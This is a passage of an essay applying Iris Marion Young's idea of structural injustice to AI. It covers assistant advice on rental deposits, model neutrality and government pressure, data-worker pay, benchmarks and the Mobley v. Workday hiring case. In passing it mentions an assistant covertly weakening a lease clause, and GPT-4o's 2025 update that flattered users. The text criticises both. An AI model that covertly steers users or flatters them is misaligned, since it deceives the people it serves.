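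Critics may object that the floor expresses Western values. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is a fair reply, but it also explains why the floor cannot catch the deposit rule. Catching it would require adding a substantive standard, such as a right to decent housing. Nussbaum's list contains such standards, and people disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about justice.

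### Settling the rules in public

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that engineers cannot settle such questions through design. For LaCroix, the right question is whether a system is aligned "enough, for whom, and at what cost". LaCroix distinguishes between the people a system acts for and the people it affects. An assistant could carry out the landlord's wishes perfectly while Sandy, who never used it, had no influence on the result. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a matter of governance, which requires institutions where affected people can contest the rules.

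Such an institution already exists for deposits. Since July 2024, California has limited most landlords to a deposit of one month's rent. A legal limit has an advantage over a remark from an assistant because it applies to all these landlords at once. If a single landlord lowers his deposit, he attracts applicants whom the others have turned away, including some who are likely to fall behind. A general limit spreads that risk. It may also lead landlords to raise rents or rely more on screening scores, but a legislature can consider that in advance and change the law if it happens. In California, the assistant should tell most landlords that a three-month deposit is illegal.

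The public has much less say over the rules for the models. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. OpenAI collects public comments on its rules and says the comments have led to many changes. But each company decides what to do with the advice. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the constitution doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for alignment, not a binding statement, and recommends drawing on human rights principles, partly to address "structural asymmetries".

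This reply also leaves the assistant without the rule it needs in the meantime. The landlord wants his clause this afternoon, and a public process may take years.

### Systemic racism and the federal government

Governments can also put pressure on what models say about injustice. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI, and its definition of the term includes incorporating concepts such as systemic racism, critical race theory and unconscious bias into AI. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

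The order has no expiry date, and in December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the order's principles into their contracts. The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't stop a company from selling the landlord a model that discusses systemic racism. But companies may prefer to train one model for all their customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its political neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

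The order's two principles can conflict. Systemic racism is partly a matter of fact. Historians and economists can test, for example, whether a high deposit excludes Black applicants in a city more often partly because banks refused to lend to their grandparents, leaving them with smaller savings. A truth-seeking model should report this where the evidence supports it. Neutrality makes more sense on whether the resulting inequality is unjust and what anyone should do about it.

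Anthropic draws a similar line in its rules for Claude. By default, Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, use neutral terms, and present several perspectives where there is no consensus. It should generally not offer unsolicited political opinions. Under these rules, if the landlord asks whether high deposits are unjust, Claude should give him the best case for both Young's view and Hayek's. Claude can tell him that many applicants don't have $3,600 without presenting either view. In a 2025 test with prompts covering hundreds of political stances, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 more even-handed than GPT-5 and about equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

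### The danger of correcting society through one model

Suppose a company decided that high deposits were unjust and trained its model to talk landlords out of them. A few employees could then change the housing market in thousands of cities where nobody had elected them. Anyone who worries about domination should find this alarming, even if they dislike high deposits. A model could have this kind of influence. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy.

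A company may also fail to notice how partial its views are. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) agrees that people's preferences are only evidence about what a model should do, since people may have "adapted to oppressive conditions". But models tend to use the language of rights, inclusion and tolerance, and Neuman warns that calling this language unbiased would make one morality, shaped by a particular history, the neutral standard for judging all others.

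Defenders of correction can reply that no model is neutral. If a landlord asks for a standard lease, the model has to fill in a deposit or ask him for the amount, and three months' rent is as much a choice as one month's. Leaving everything to users also gives landlords more power than tenants, because landlords write the leases. Both points are right, but the two approaches still carry different risks. When thousands of landlords decide separately, they make different mistakes, and some will notice that a smaller deposit works. If a company's favoured policy leads landlords to sell their flats, it will do so wherever people use the model.

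Askell and Carlsmith suggest judging the legitimacy of power by whether people gain and use it through a fair process, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. They mean these questions mainly for coups and election fraud, but they also help with smaller matters. A model that secretly wrote a weaker clause, or changed three months to one and hoped the landlord wouldn't notice, would clearly not be acting openly. A published rule that the assistant should mention effects on applicants is open, and the landlord can ignore what the assistant says. Accountability is still a problem, since tenants and landlords cannot vote out an AI company.

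The power objection is therefore a strong reason not to refuse requests or covertly steer users, but a much weaker reason not to give them accurate information they can disregard. Since the landlord has asked for a deposit of three months' rent and the law allows it, the assistant should write the clause. It can mention once that the tenant could pay in instalments. If he asks only for a standard lease, it should tell him the legal limit and ask what deposit he wants, because any figure it supplied by default would end up in thousands of other leases.

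## Who is responsible for changing an unjust process that involves AI

An assistant that mentions paying the deposit in instalments may help a few applicants, but the usual deposit in the landlord's city will still be three months' rent. Landlords, tenants, banks and legislators would have to act together to change that, and none of them caused it alone. Young starts from the example of sweatshops to explain what people in this position owe. Sweatshops resemble one part of the AI industry more closely than housing does, because AI companies also buy much of the human labour behind their models through chains of contractors.

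### The shoppers' excuse

American campaigners against sweatshops handed out leaflets in front of Gap, Nike and Disney shops, calling on customers to take responsibility for conditions in the factories. Many people found this absurd, because somebody else ran the factories, often on the other side of the world, and the customers had never mistreated anyone there. Young agreed that the customers were usually not to blame, but she thought they were still connected to the conditions in the factories.

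Most sweatshop workers are women and girls, some only 13 or 14 years old. In busy seasons they work 10 to 16 hours a day, often in hot rooms with blocked exits and for less than the legal minimum wage. Those who try to form a union risk their jobs and sometimes their lives.

Young takes her example of a supply chain from the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman. The American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among several factories, which gave some of it to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Workers' wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price, or under $1.80 on a $30 shirt. The big brands usually made large profits, while small subcontractors could barely stay in business.

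### How far blame reaches

Under what Young calls the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if they caused it by acting voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. A company can count as a single agent. Someone who acted under duress, or who had a good excuse for not knowing the facts, is less responsible or not responsible at all.

Young wanted to keep this model. She thought factory owners who break labour law should face punishment, as should the thugs who beat workers and the managers who hire the thugs. She also saw no excuse for American governments that fail to enforce labour standards at home.

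Many of the people closest to the harm can point to pressures they do not control. Suppose a subcontractor gets $2 for sewing a shirt and spends $1 on wages and 90 cents on everything else. If he raises wages by 20%, his profit of 10 cents becomes a loss of 10 cents, and the exporter can move the order to another factory. The government of a poor country may say it needs the jobs and will lose them to its neighbours if it enforces its own rules. Such excuses are often only partly true. Still, the companies with the most money and power are several contracts away from the workers, so it is hard to show that any of them caused a particular worker's injury.

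### The social connection model

Young therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. She identifies five features that distinguish this model from the liability model.

Responsibility for changing an unjust process extends beyond the culprits. A court has to separate the guilty from everyone else, but convicting a thug does not release the brand or its customers from their own responsibility.

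It also calls background conditions into question. Courts usually treat a crime as a departure from an acceptable normal state, which they try to restore. In the clothing trade, the normal state is a large part of the problem. Fashion seasons produce rush orders, companies spend more on advertising than on workers' pay, and high unemployment means that even the worst job attracts several applicants.

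Under this model, responsibility is more about preventing future harm than answering for past harm. The clothing trade will go on causing harm until people change it, unlike a robbery, which is over by the time anyone stands trial. Campaigners rarely ask for a sweatshop to close, because others are likely to open elsewhere.

The responsibility is shared, so each person bears part of it personally, although nobody can measure the parts. Young borrows from the philosopher Larry May the distinction between shared responsibility and responsibility that belongs only to a group. A corporation, for example, can be responsible for something even if no individual in it is.

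Finally, people can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. One shopper who boycotts every suspicious brand will not change a factory, but a city can do more. In April 2003, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions. Young calls this kind of responsibility political, and she includes in it persuading other people that a wrong exists and that they could end it together.

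The workers share the responsibility because they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about the factories. Researchers whom Young cites found that employer-run monitoring schemes often fail, or even harm workers, when workers have no real part in them. She adds that where organising is dangerous, workers can act only with support from others, who may live far away and have much less to lose.

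### Young's four guides

Sharing a responsibility does not mean having equal shares. In a talk that the Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarises, Young offered four guides for people who "cannot do everything about all things":

- *Power* is the capacity to influence the process.
- *Privilege* is a favourable position in the process, which often brings resources and makes it easier to change one's habits.
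- *Interest* is what someone stands to gain from change, so the victims usually have the most.
- *Collective ability* is membership of a group, such as a union, a church or a student society, that can already organise people.

For example, a student who buys a sweatshirt with her university's name on it has almost no power over the factory, and better conditions there would not benefit her. But she is one of perhaps 20,000 students, and the university decides which companies may use its name. The guides point to a campus campaign, which is likely to achieve more than a private boycott.

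### Blame for doing nothing

Nussbaum objected in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice* that someone who ought to take up a responsibility and lets the time for it pass has done something wrong. She concluded that people who ignore a structural injustice for long enough must become guilty after all.

Browne replies in her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection that Nussbaum's view would make politics impossible. Rosa, the London tenant, contributes in tiny ways to thousands of injustices, and that view seems to require her to act on every one. Browne prefers to think of political responsibility as something like an imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, which leaves people free to decide when and how to fulfil it.

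This answers only an extreme version of the objection. People may choose their charities, but a rich man who never gives anything has still failed in his duty. Likewise, it is unfair to blame Rosa for working on clean water instead of London's housing, but fair to blame her if she does nothing about any injustice for thirty years. Young leaves some room for this. As her reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, she lets citizens decide how much they can do but thinks others may criticise them for doing too little. It seems best to accept a limited form of Nussbaum's point, that Rosa can be at fault for not doing her part, though this is a much smaller fault than causing homelessness.

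Beck thinks Young should never have separated political responsibility from guilt. Young believed she had found a similar separation in the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote about Germany after the Nazis: "Where all are guilty, nobody is." Beck points out that Arendt was attacking talk of collective guilt because it helped guilty individuals hide. Arendt accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse for withdrawing from politics, which implies that people with some power could be at fault for withdrawing. Beck proposes replacing Young's two models with two forms of responsibility, one for direct dealings between people and one for structures. Both can be backward-looking or forward-looking, and both can involve blame.

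### Whether liability would be enough

Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, argue that an improved liability model could achieve most of what Young wanted. They note that holding one agent liable does not absolve another. Suppose two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join and destroy it. Both people are liable, even though one fire would have been enough. Similarly, a brand that demands ever faster and cheaper production can be liable along with the factory owner. Barry and Ferracioli would assign some of the burden of reform to anyone who helps sustain unjust rules, can find out about better ones, and can support those better rules without great sacrifice.

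They also argue that a forward-looking view of responsibility has drawbacks. If only present capacity counts, a company that ignored abuses for twenty years owes no more than one that has just entered the trade. A country that wasted its money on weapons could leave more prudent neighbours to pay for better working conditions. And anyone who expects their past inaction to be disregarded has little reason to act now.

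Young's model doesn't ignore the past completely, so these objections don't defeat it. She says that it looks *more* forward than backward, and she keeps liability alongside it. A brand that knew about locked exits and did nothing can owe compensation to the workers as well as help with reform. It is less clear how past neglect should affect the brand's share in the reform, and Barry and Ferracioli are right that Young needed to say more about this.

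Their own proposal works better for brands than for shoppers. The two people who lit the fires can split the cost of one house, but nobody can calculate what ten million customers each owe for a factory's missing fire escape. In practice, the customers would have to agree on a collective remedy, as Young recommends.

The two sides also disagree about what moves people to act. Young thought that people who feel accused make excuses or blame someone else. Barry and Ferracioli reply that blaming Nike by name helped the anti-sweatshop movement mobilise ordinary consumers. Both could be true, since an accusation may make executives defensive while winning over the people watching.

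### Why the powerful owe more

In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, McKeown objects instead that describing a clothing multinational as one participant among millions in a common task greatly understates its responsibility. She thinks that agents who could relieve an injustice and fail to, or who deliberately keep it going, bear moral responsibility for it and may deserve blame.

McKeown also explains how people with less power can affect such companies. She draws on the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who held that one person's power over another depends on the cooperation of third parties. A landlord's threat of eviction works because courts and police will carry it out. A clothing company likewise relies on governments, lenders and consumers. Workers can ask these third parties to withdraw their support, or build a rival source of power, such as a union.

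McKeown's complaint seems right about companies that lobby against higher wages, because lobbying is a specific act that can be traced to them. It is harder to apply to a company that merely fails to lead. To blame that company, we have to know what it could have changed, at what cost, and whether its competitors would have undone the benefit. Young says that power affects how much responsibility people have, but she gives the powerful too little reason to fear criticism for not using their power.

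Critics most often fault Young for being vague. Beck agrees with critics that "social connection" covers too much, since nearly everyone in the world economy has some connection with everyone else. The four guides aren't precise enough to determine exactly what to do, and they can conflict. For example, oil-exporting countries have great power over climate change but a financial interest in leaving things as they are.

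That conflict matters less if we use power to identify who could make a change and interest to identify who is likely to demand it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* paraphrases Young as saying that people who benefit from a structure usually need pressure before they will act, and that the political responsibility of less powerful people often amounts to little more than applying that pressure.

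### From Google to its raters

Data workers write, label and rate the examples that developers use to train and test AI models. As in the clothing trade, a distant client sets the specifications, and customers rarely know who did the work. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes this work as often precarious, with low and unstable pay, isolation and psychological distress. Data workers need the income and work under strict instructions, so their labels tend to reflect the client's views more than their own.

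Google hired GlobalLogic, a company owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, to rate answers from its chatbot, Gemini. GlobalLogic employed some raters itself and found others through outside firms. Most of them lived in the United States. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in *Wired* that specialist raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those from outside firms earned $18 to $22 for the same work. The month before, more than 200 contractors had lost their jobs without warning during a dispute over pay and job insecurity. Some workers thought the company was trying to silence their protests, and two had filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to organise.

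Google's response was much like the shoppers'. A spokesperson said that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that these employers were responsible for the raters' working conditions. Google added that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

Pay can be far lower in poorer countries. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for work in Kenya, where employees labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help build a safety filter. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of the fee. Sama said the fee also had to cover costs such as infrastructure and supervisors.

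The Kenyan case is closer to Young's. The American raters earned at least twice the federal minimum wage of $7.25, and calling their workplace a sweatshop would be an exaggeration. Their complaint is more about domination than deprivation, since companies further up the chain can end their jobs at short notice and the raters have little say. If GlobalLogic did dismiss people for organising, that would be an ordinary wrong, and the liability model would fit it. But a ruling against GlobalLogic would not change how AI companies buy this kind of work.

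### What each of them could do

The table applies Young's guides to six participants in such a chain.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Sets the budget and the contract | Large | Better data, but higher costs | Can agree standards with rivals |
| Contractor | Sets pay within that budget | Moderate | Mainly if competitors must change too | Trade associations |
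| Engineer | Writes instructions and time limits | High salary | More careful ratings | Colleagues, sometimes a union |
| Business customer | Can put conditions in a contract | Cheaper products | Avoiding a scandal | Joint purchasing |
| User | Almost none alone | A cheap or free service | Small | Employer, university or union |
| State | Makes and enforces the law | Tax revenue and investment | Depends on voters | Agreements with other states |

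An AI company could write minimum pay, notice periods and realistic task times into its contracts. A raise of $10 an hour would close the pay gap that Bansal reported. If Google funded that raise for 1,000 raters who each work 2,000 hours a year, it would cost $20 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the raise would take roughly $1 of every $17,500. Google cannot plausibly claim, as a poor subcontractor might, that it can't afford to pay more.

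Higher pay might also lead some raters to lose their jobs, especially since companies already use AI models for part of this work. If Google responded by cutting a fifth of the raters, 800 people would earn more and 200 would lose all their income from rating. Economists made a similar argument about sweatshops. Young replied that where normal wages are below subsistence, this is more a reason to reject normal market conditions than to reject living wages. Her reply is somewhat persuasive for raters in Nairobi, but less so for an American earning $20 an hour, who might care more about three months' notice than about a raise.

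The contractor has less freedom. If GlobalLogic charged $40 an hour, paid $30 in wages and spent $8 on everything else, a $3 raise would put it at a loss. It could still give reasonable notice and leave organisers alone, and neither has to cost much. It also has a reason to support a legal minimum for the whole industry, because its rivals could no longer undercut it.

An engineer can do a lot for raters without changing their pay. If she allows fifteen minutes for a task that takes twenty, raters have to rush or work unpaid, and she gets worse data. She can time herself on a few tasks before setting the limit. To change wages, she has to act with others. Google's engineers can join the same union as its contract workers, the Alphabet Workers Union, and engineers risk less than raters do by speaking up.

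In many companies, nobody has the job of dealing with such problems. At the talk that the Carnegie Council summarised, an IBM employee said she knew of no part of the company responsible for injustices in production, and guessed that the people in charge of brand image handled them. Young replied that the pressure mostly comes from outside, and that some companies had appointed staff to keep track of it.

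Large customers can put some pressure on AI companies. A university about to buy 50,000 chatbot accounts can ask who rates the chatbot's answers and what they earn, and can make an independent audit a condition of the contract. A company may brush off one university, but it would find twenty that buy together harder to ignore. An individual who cancels a $20 subscription will probably achieve nothing for the raters, so she would do better to press her university or employer to ask these questions. She may also reasonably decide to work on a different injustice instead.

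Governments can turn part of this shared responsibility into legal liability. A 2021 California law makes clothing brands jointly liable when their contractors in the state underpay garment workers. A similar law for data work would give AI companies a strong reason to check what their contractors in the state pay, but it would not protect workers in Kenya. Kenya's government may fear, like the governments of poor countries that Young describes, that strict rules will drive the work elsewhere. Countries that host data work could reduce this risk by agreeing on common minimum standards.

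Raters know best which deadlines are impossible and which complaints go unanswered, so an audit that leaves them out will miss a lot. But a rater who speaks up may lose her income, which is a good reason for engineers and customers to take on more of the work.

The guides are therefore more useful than the charge of vagueness suggests. They give different tasks to a company, an engineer and a customer. They don't settle how much anyone has to sacrifice, such as whether the engineer should risk her job. Most accounts of moral duty leave that question open too, but the gap is more serious in a theory meant mainly to guide action.

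### The designers of algorithms

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh applies the same guides to the designers of Mandy's loan algorithm and to the company behind it, which had helped to price her out of housing. Only a few people choose the fairness metric, so part of their responsibility is to ask whether it contributes to the injustice. The company has much more power than its designers and correspondingly more responsibility. Kasirzadeh also warns that specialisation can hide responsibility. A computer scientist who thinks her job ends with a fair algorithm may overlook that, as a citizen, she can also work with others against high rents.

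This is sensible as long as it doesn't make designers responsible for everyone else's part. An engineer at the lender can find out whether borrowers like Mandy are deeper in debt two years later and tell her managers, but she can't build flats. If the company gave her a workshop on structural injustice and went on driving up house prices, it would be using her conscience as an excuse for not changing its own conduct.

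The repair of the American hospital algorithm is a better example of forward-looking responsibility, because the researchers and the manufacturer worked on it together without first proving that anyone was at fault. Their cooperation depended on the manufacturer's goodwill. If a manufacturer refused to act on evidence of bias, it would be reasonable to blame it for the harm that followed.

### Whether AI benchmarks are an avoidable injustice

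Branford and Kraft extend the argument to AI research. People compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies whose models score highest win customers, citations and public trust, so researchers everywhere work to raise the same scores.

Branford and Kraft find four of Young's five forms of oppression in this competition. Researchers with little money help improve the field's scores, while rich companies collect most of the profit (exploitation). People who lack computing power or work on neglected languages are overlooked (marginalisation). Other researchers have to compete under rules they did not set, and the public has to take the results on trust (powerlessness). The standards of a few Western institutions are treated as neutral (cultural imperialism). One study they cite found that several of the 20 question-answering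 benchmarks it examined had too many questions about men and Western places.

Branford and Kraft call benchmarking an avoidable structural injustice, in McKeown's sense, because its harms are now foreseeable and the largest companies could do something about them. No one planned the injustice, and most researchers mean well.

Some of their evidence concerns ordinary misconduct. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and both organisations kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". In both cases particular people can answer for what they did, and we don't need a theory of structure to criticise them.

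The argument must also show that benchmarking puts a large group under a systematic threat of deprivation or domination. Researchers at small laboratories don't seem to meet this condition. They may lose prestige and have to work on problems they find dull, but most are highly educated and have other good options. Young described powerlessness mainly as a condition of nonprofessionals, and Branford and Kraft admit that professional researchers complicate her account. Data workers who write test questions for low pay have a stronger claim, but their trouble comes from the labour market and their contracts, since they would be no better off writing training examples at the same rate.

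Benchmarking's role in structural injustice is clearest for people whose languages the popular tests leave out. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on English data that will raise its model's headline score by a point, or on Javanese data that won't affect the score at all. It will probably choose English, and so will its competitors. Millions of people then get worse answers about their health or their rights. But Javanese would still have too little text without leaderboards, so benchmarking contributes to a structural injustice but isn't one in its own right.

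It is fair to call that contribution "avoidable." If only one company published its Javanese results, it might look worse than rivals that published only English ones, but the largest companies could agree to report the same languages. Branford and Kraft would rather have regulators provide places where affected people can debate and contest how AI systems are tested for each particular use. European law already requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate. If regulators asked for results in the languages of the people a system will serve, no company would be at a disadvantage for going first.

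## Where the concept fits AI poorly

Structural injustice fits only part of the problem with benchmarks, and it fits some other AI cases worse. Young developed the concept for housing and clothing markets, which nobody controls. An AI model usually has an owner, whom people may be able to sue, and some of the harm models cause is unrelated to anyone's social position.

### When one company can change the model

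In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users complained that it now flattered them absurdly. The company withdrew the update within days and so changed the model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people, whereas nobody could end the housing shortage in Sandy's city with a single decision.

Such control achieves less when a model helps allocate something scarce. Suppose 1,200 households, 300 of them single-parent families, compete for 1,000 flats. Every landlord uses the same screening company, whose model wrongly scores single parents so low that they make up all 200 of the households left without a flat. The company could end this pattern at any time by repairing the model. The losses would then fall evenly, on 50 single-parent families and 150 other households, but 200 households would still go without because the company cannot add flats.

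McKeown would presumably call the pattern avoidable, at least once the company knew about it. A sceptic could say that it was never structural. If one company can end an injustice by changing one model, the wrong seems to lie in that company's conduct, and the ordinary idea of negligence describes it well because the company sold a product without checking whom it would exclude. Unlike Young's concept, negligence also identifies whom the families can complain about.

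The best reply is that the faulty scores did so much damage only because of the families' position. In a city with 1,500 flats, some landlords would have had to accept low scores or leave their flats empty, and the same fault might have added a few weeks to a single parent's search. Negligence put single parents last, but coming last meant having no home because flats were scarce and landlords relied on one supplier. "Avoidable" seems the right label for this case. The flattery in GPT-4o, by contrast, was just a defect, since it affected users whatever their position and withdrawing the update ended it.

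### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that he was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability.

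A hundred rejections prove little by themselves. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to a job, about 13% of people who sent 100 would fail every time. But Mobley's case now rests on *disparate impact*, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude him. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable when a seemingly neutral practice excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group without a good business reason.

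The Supreme Court established the disparate-impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma for all but its worst-paid jobs. In 1960, after generations of segregated schooling, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the rule did the same jobs well without a diploma. The Court ruled that the company could not impose such a requirement unless it related to the job. Duke Power had not created the segregated schools, so American law has dealt with at least one product of an unjust structure for more than fifty years.

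Workday argued that these laws did not apply to it because it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could count as the employers' agent because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated to its software part of the work of rejecting applicants. Otherwise, an employer could escape the law by buying a product to do its hiring.

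In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to tell other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join his age claim. Workday had objected that employers use its software differently and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) held that the applicants' claims shared a central question, whether the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage. Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage. To win, the applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity.

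Two rulings in 2026 also went mostly against Workday. In March, Lin confirmed that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the question could reach the Supreme Court. In June, she let claims under California law go ahead for people who live and seek work in other states. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under California law Workday answers for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. Workday denies all this, saying in a statement included in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)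 that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the lawsuit's age claim, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants. She will hear both matters on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

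If Lin breaks up the group, most of the claims will probably disappear, whether or not they are good. Suppose a statistical expert costs $300,000. Split among 15,000 people, that is $20 each, but hardly anyone would pay the full amount alone to recover a few months' lost wages.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000, and that each customer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people get rejected without the software too, but it can't show whether the software makes rejection more likely for older people, because people who got the job had no reason to join the lawsuit.

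A better test would compare similarly qualified older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature. If employers without it interviewed 12% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones, while those with it interviewed 12% and 7%, that would suggest the feature lowers the interview rate for older applicants by three percentage points. This test is hard to run here. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, and Law360 reports that a judge let the company withhold its own bias tests because of attorney-client privilege.

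### What remains of disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, backed Mobley when Workday tried to get the case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact in April 2025, and both the EEOC and the Justice Department have stopped bringing cases on that basis.

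In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to take race into account. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and name an alternative that would be fairer and work equally well. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since moved to withdraw the guidelines.

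The doctrine nevertheless remains law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) explains that the opinion does not bind courts or prevent lawsuits by private individuals and states. The opinion also concerns Title VII, whereas Mobley's age claim rests on a different statute. Legal scholars, however, see the opinion as preparation for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

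Some states are moving in the other direction. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Illinois now prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. In Connecticut, employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that an automated tool was involved. But such laws need enforcement, and the New York state comptroller found in December 2025 that New York City had enforced its own law on hiring algorithms ineffectively.

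Where disparate impact law applies, it is more useful to a lawyer for rejected applicants than Young's concept of structural injustice. A disparate impact claim has a specific defendant, requires proof that a particular practice caused the disparity, and can lead to compensation.

A defender of Young can reply that the law protects only certain groups. Suppose a model marks down everyone with a two-year gap in their work history. A woman who spent those years caring for her mother might have a claim if the rule excludes disproportionately many women. A man who did the same probably has no claim, and neither does someone whose local factory shut, although the model marks them down too. The doctrine also depends on the courts' support. If the Supreme Court overruled *Griggs*, people excluded because of their schooling would lose a legal remedy, but their exclusion would be as unjust as before.

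### Outcomes that nobody controls

In 2011 a biology textbook called *The Making of a Fly* reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon because two booksellers had left pricing to software. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, and the other set its price slightly below the first's, so both prices rose by about 27% each round. Nobody planned the result and neither seller controlled it alone, but it wasn't unjust, because used copies were still on sale for about $35.

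The lack of a culprit is not evidence of injustice. When an outcome with no culprit does serious harm, people may want to know who should answer for it. Two other concepts address that question more directly than Young's.

The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase about government officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Earlier models had hardware that prevented overdoses, but the manufacturer relied on software in the new one. Programmers wrote faulty code, managers tested it too little, and the company was slow to believe reports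 from hospitals, so each person at fault could blame someone else.

A *responsibility gap* can open even if a single person builds the machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that controlling something requires being able to predict it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen. If it then injures someone, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

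Matthias's responsibility gap is probably narrower than he thought. A company that puts an unpredictable machine in a hospital controls that decision, even if it can't control what the machine does next. Where a gap remains, a legislature can make the manufacturer pay for injuries regardless of fault. Nissenbaum recommended such strict liability for software, partly because it would give companies a strong reason to be careful.

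Neither problem amounts to structural injustice. The Therac-25's victims happened to be treated at hospitals that used the machine, on days when it malfunctioned. A wealthy patient would have been in as much danger as a poor one.

But whether someone faces a responsibility gap can depend on their social position. Suppose a doctor checks every AI diagnosis at a city's private hospitals, while the public clinics let the model decide alone. A private patient with a missed tumour can sue the doctor. A clinic patient with a missed tumour is told that the model was unpredictable and nobody was at fault. If this happens across the country, poor patients bear more of the errors and more of the cost. Strict liability would compensate them, but explaining why they keep getting the unchecked model still requires Young's concept.

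### Harms that fall on everyone

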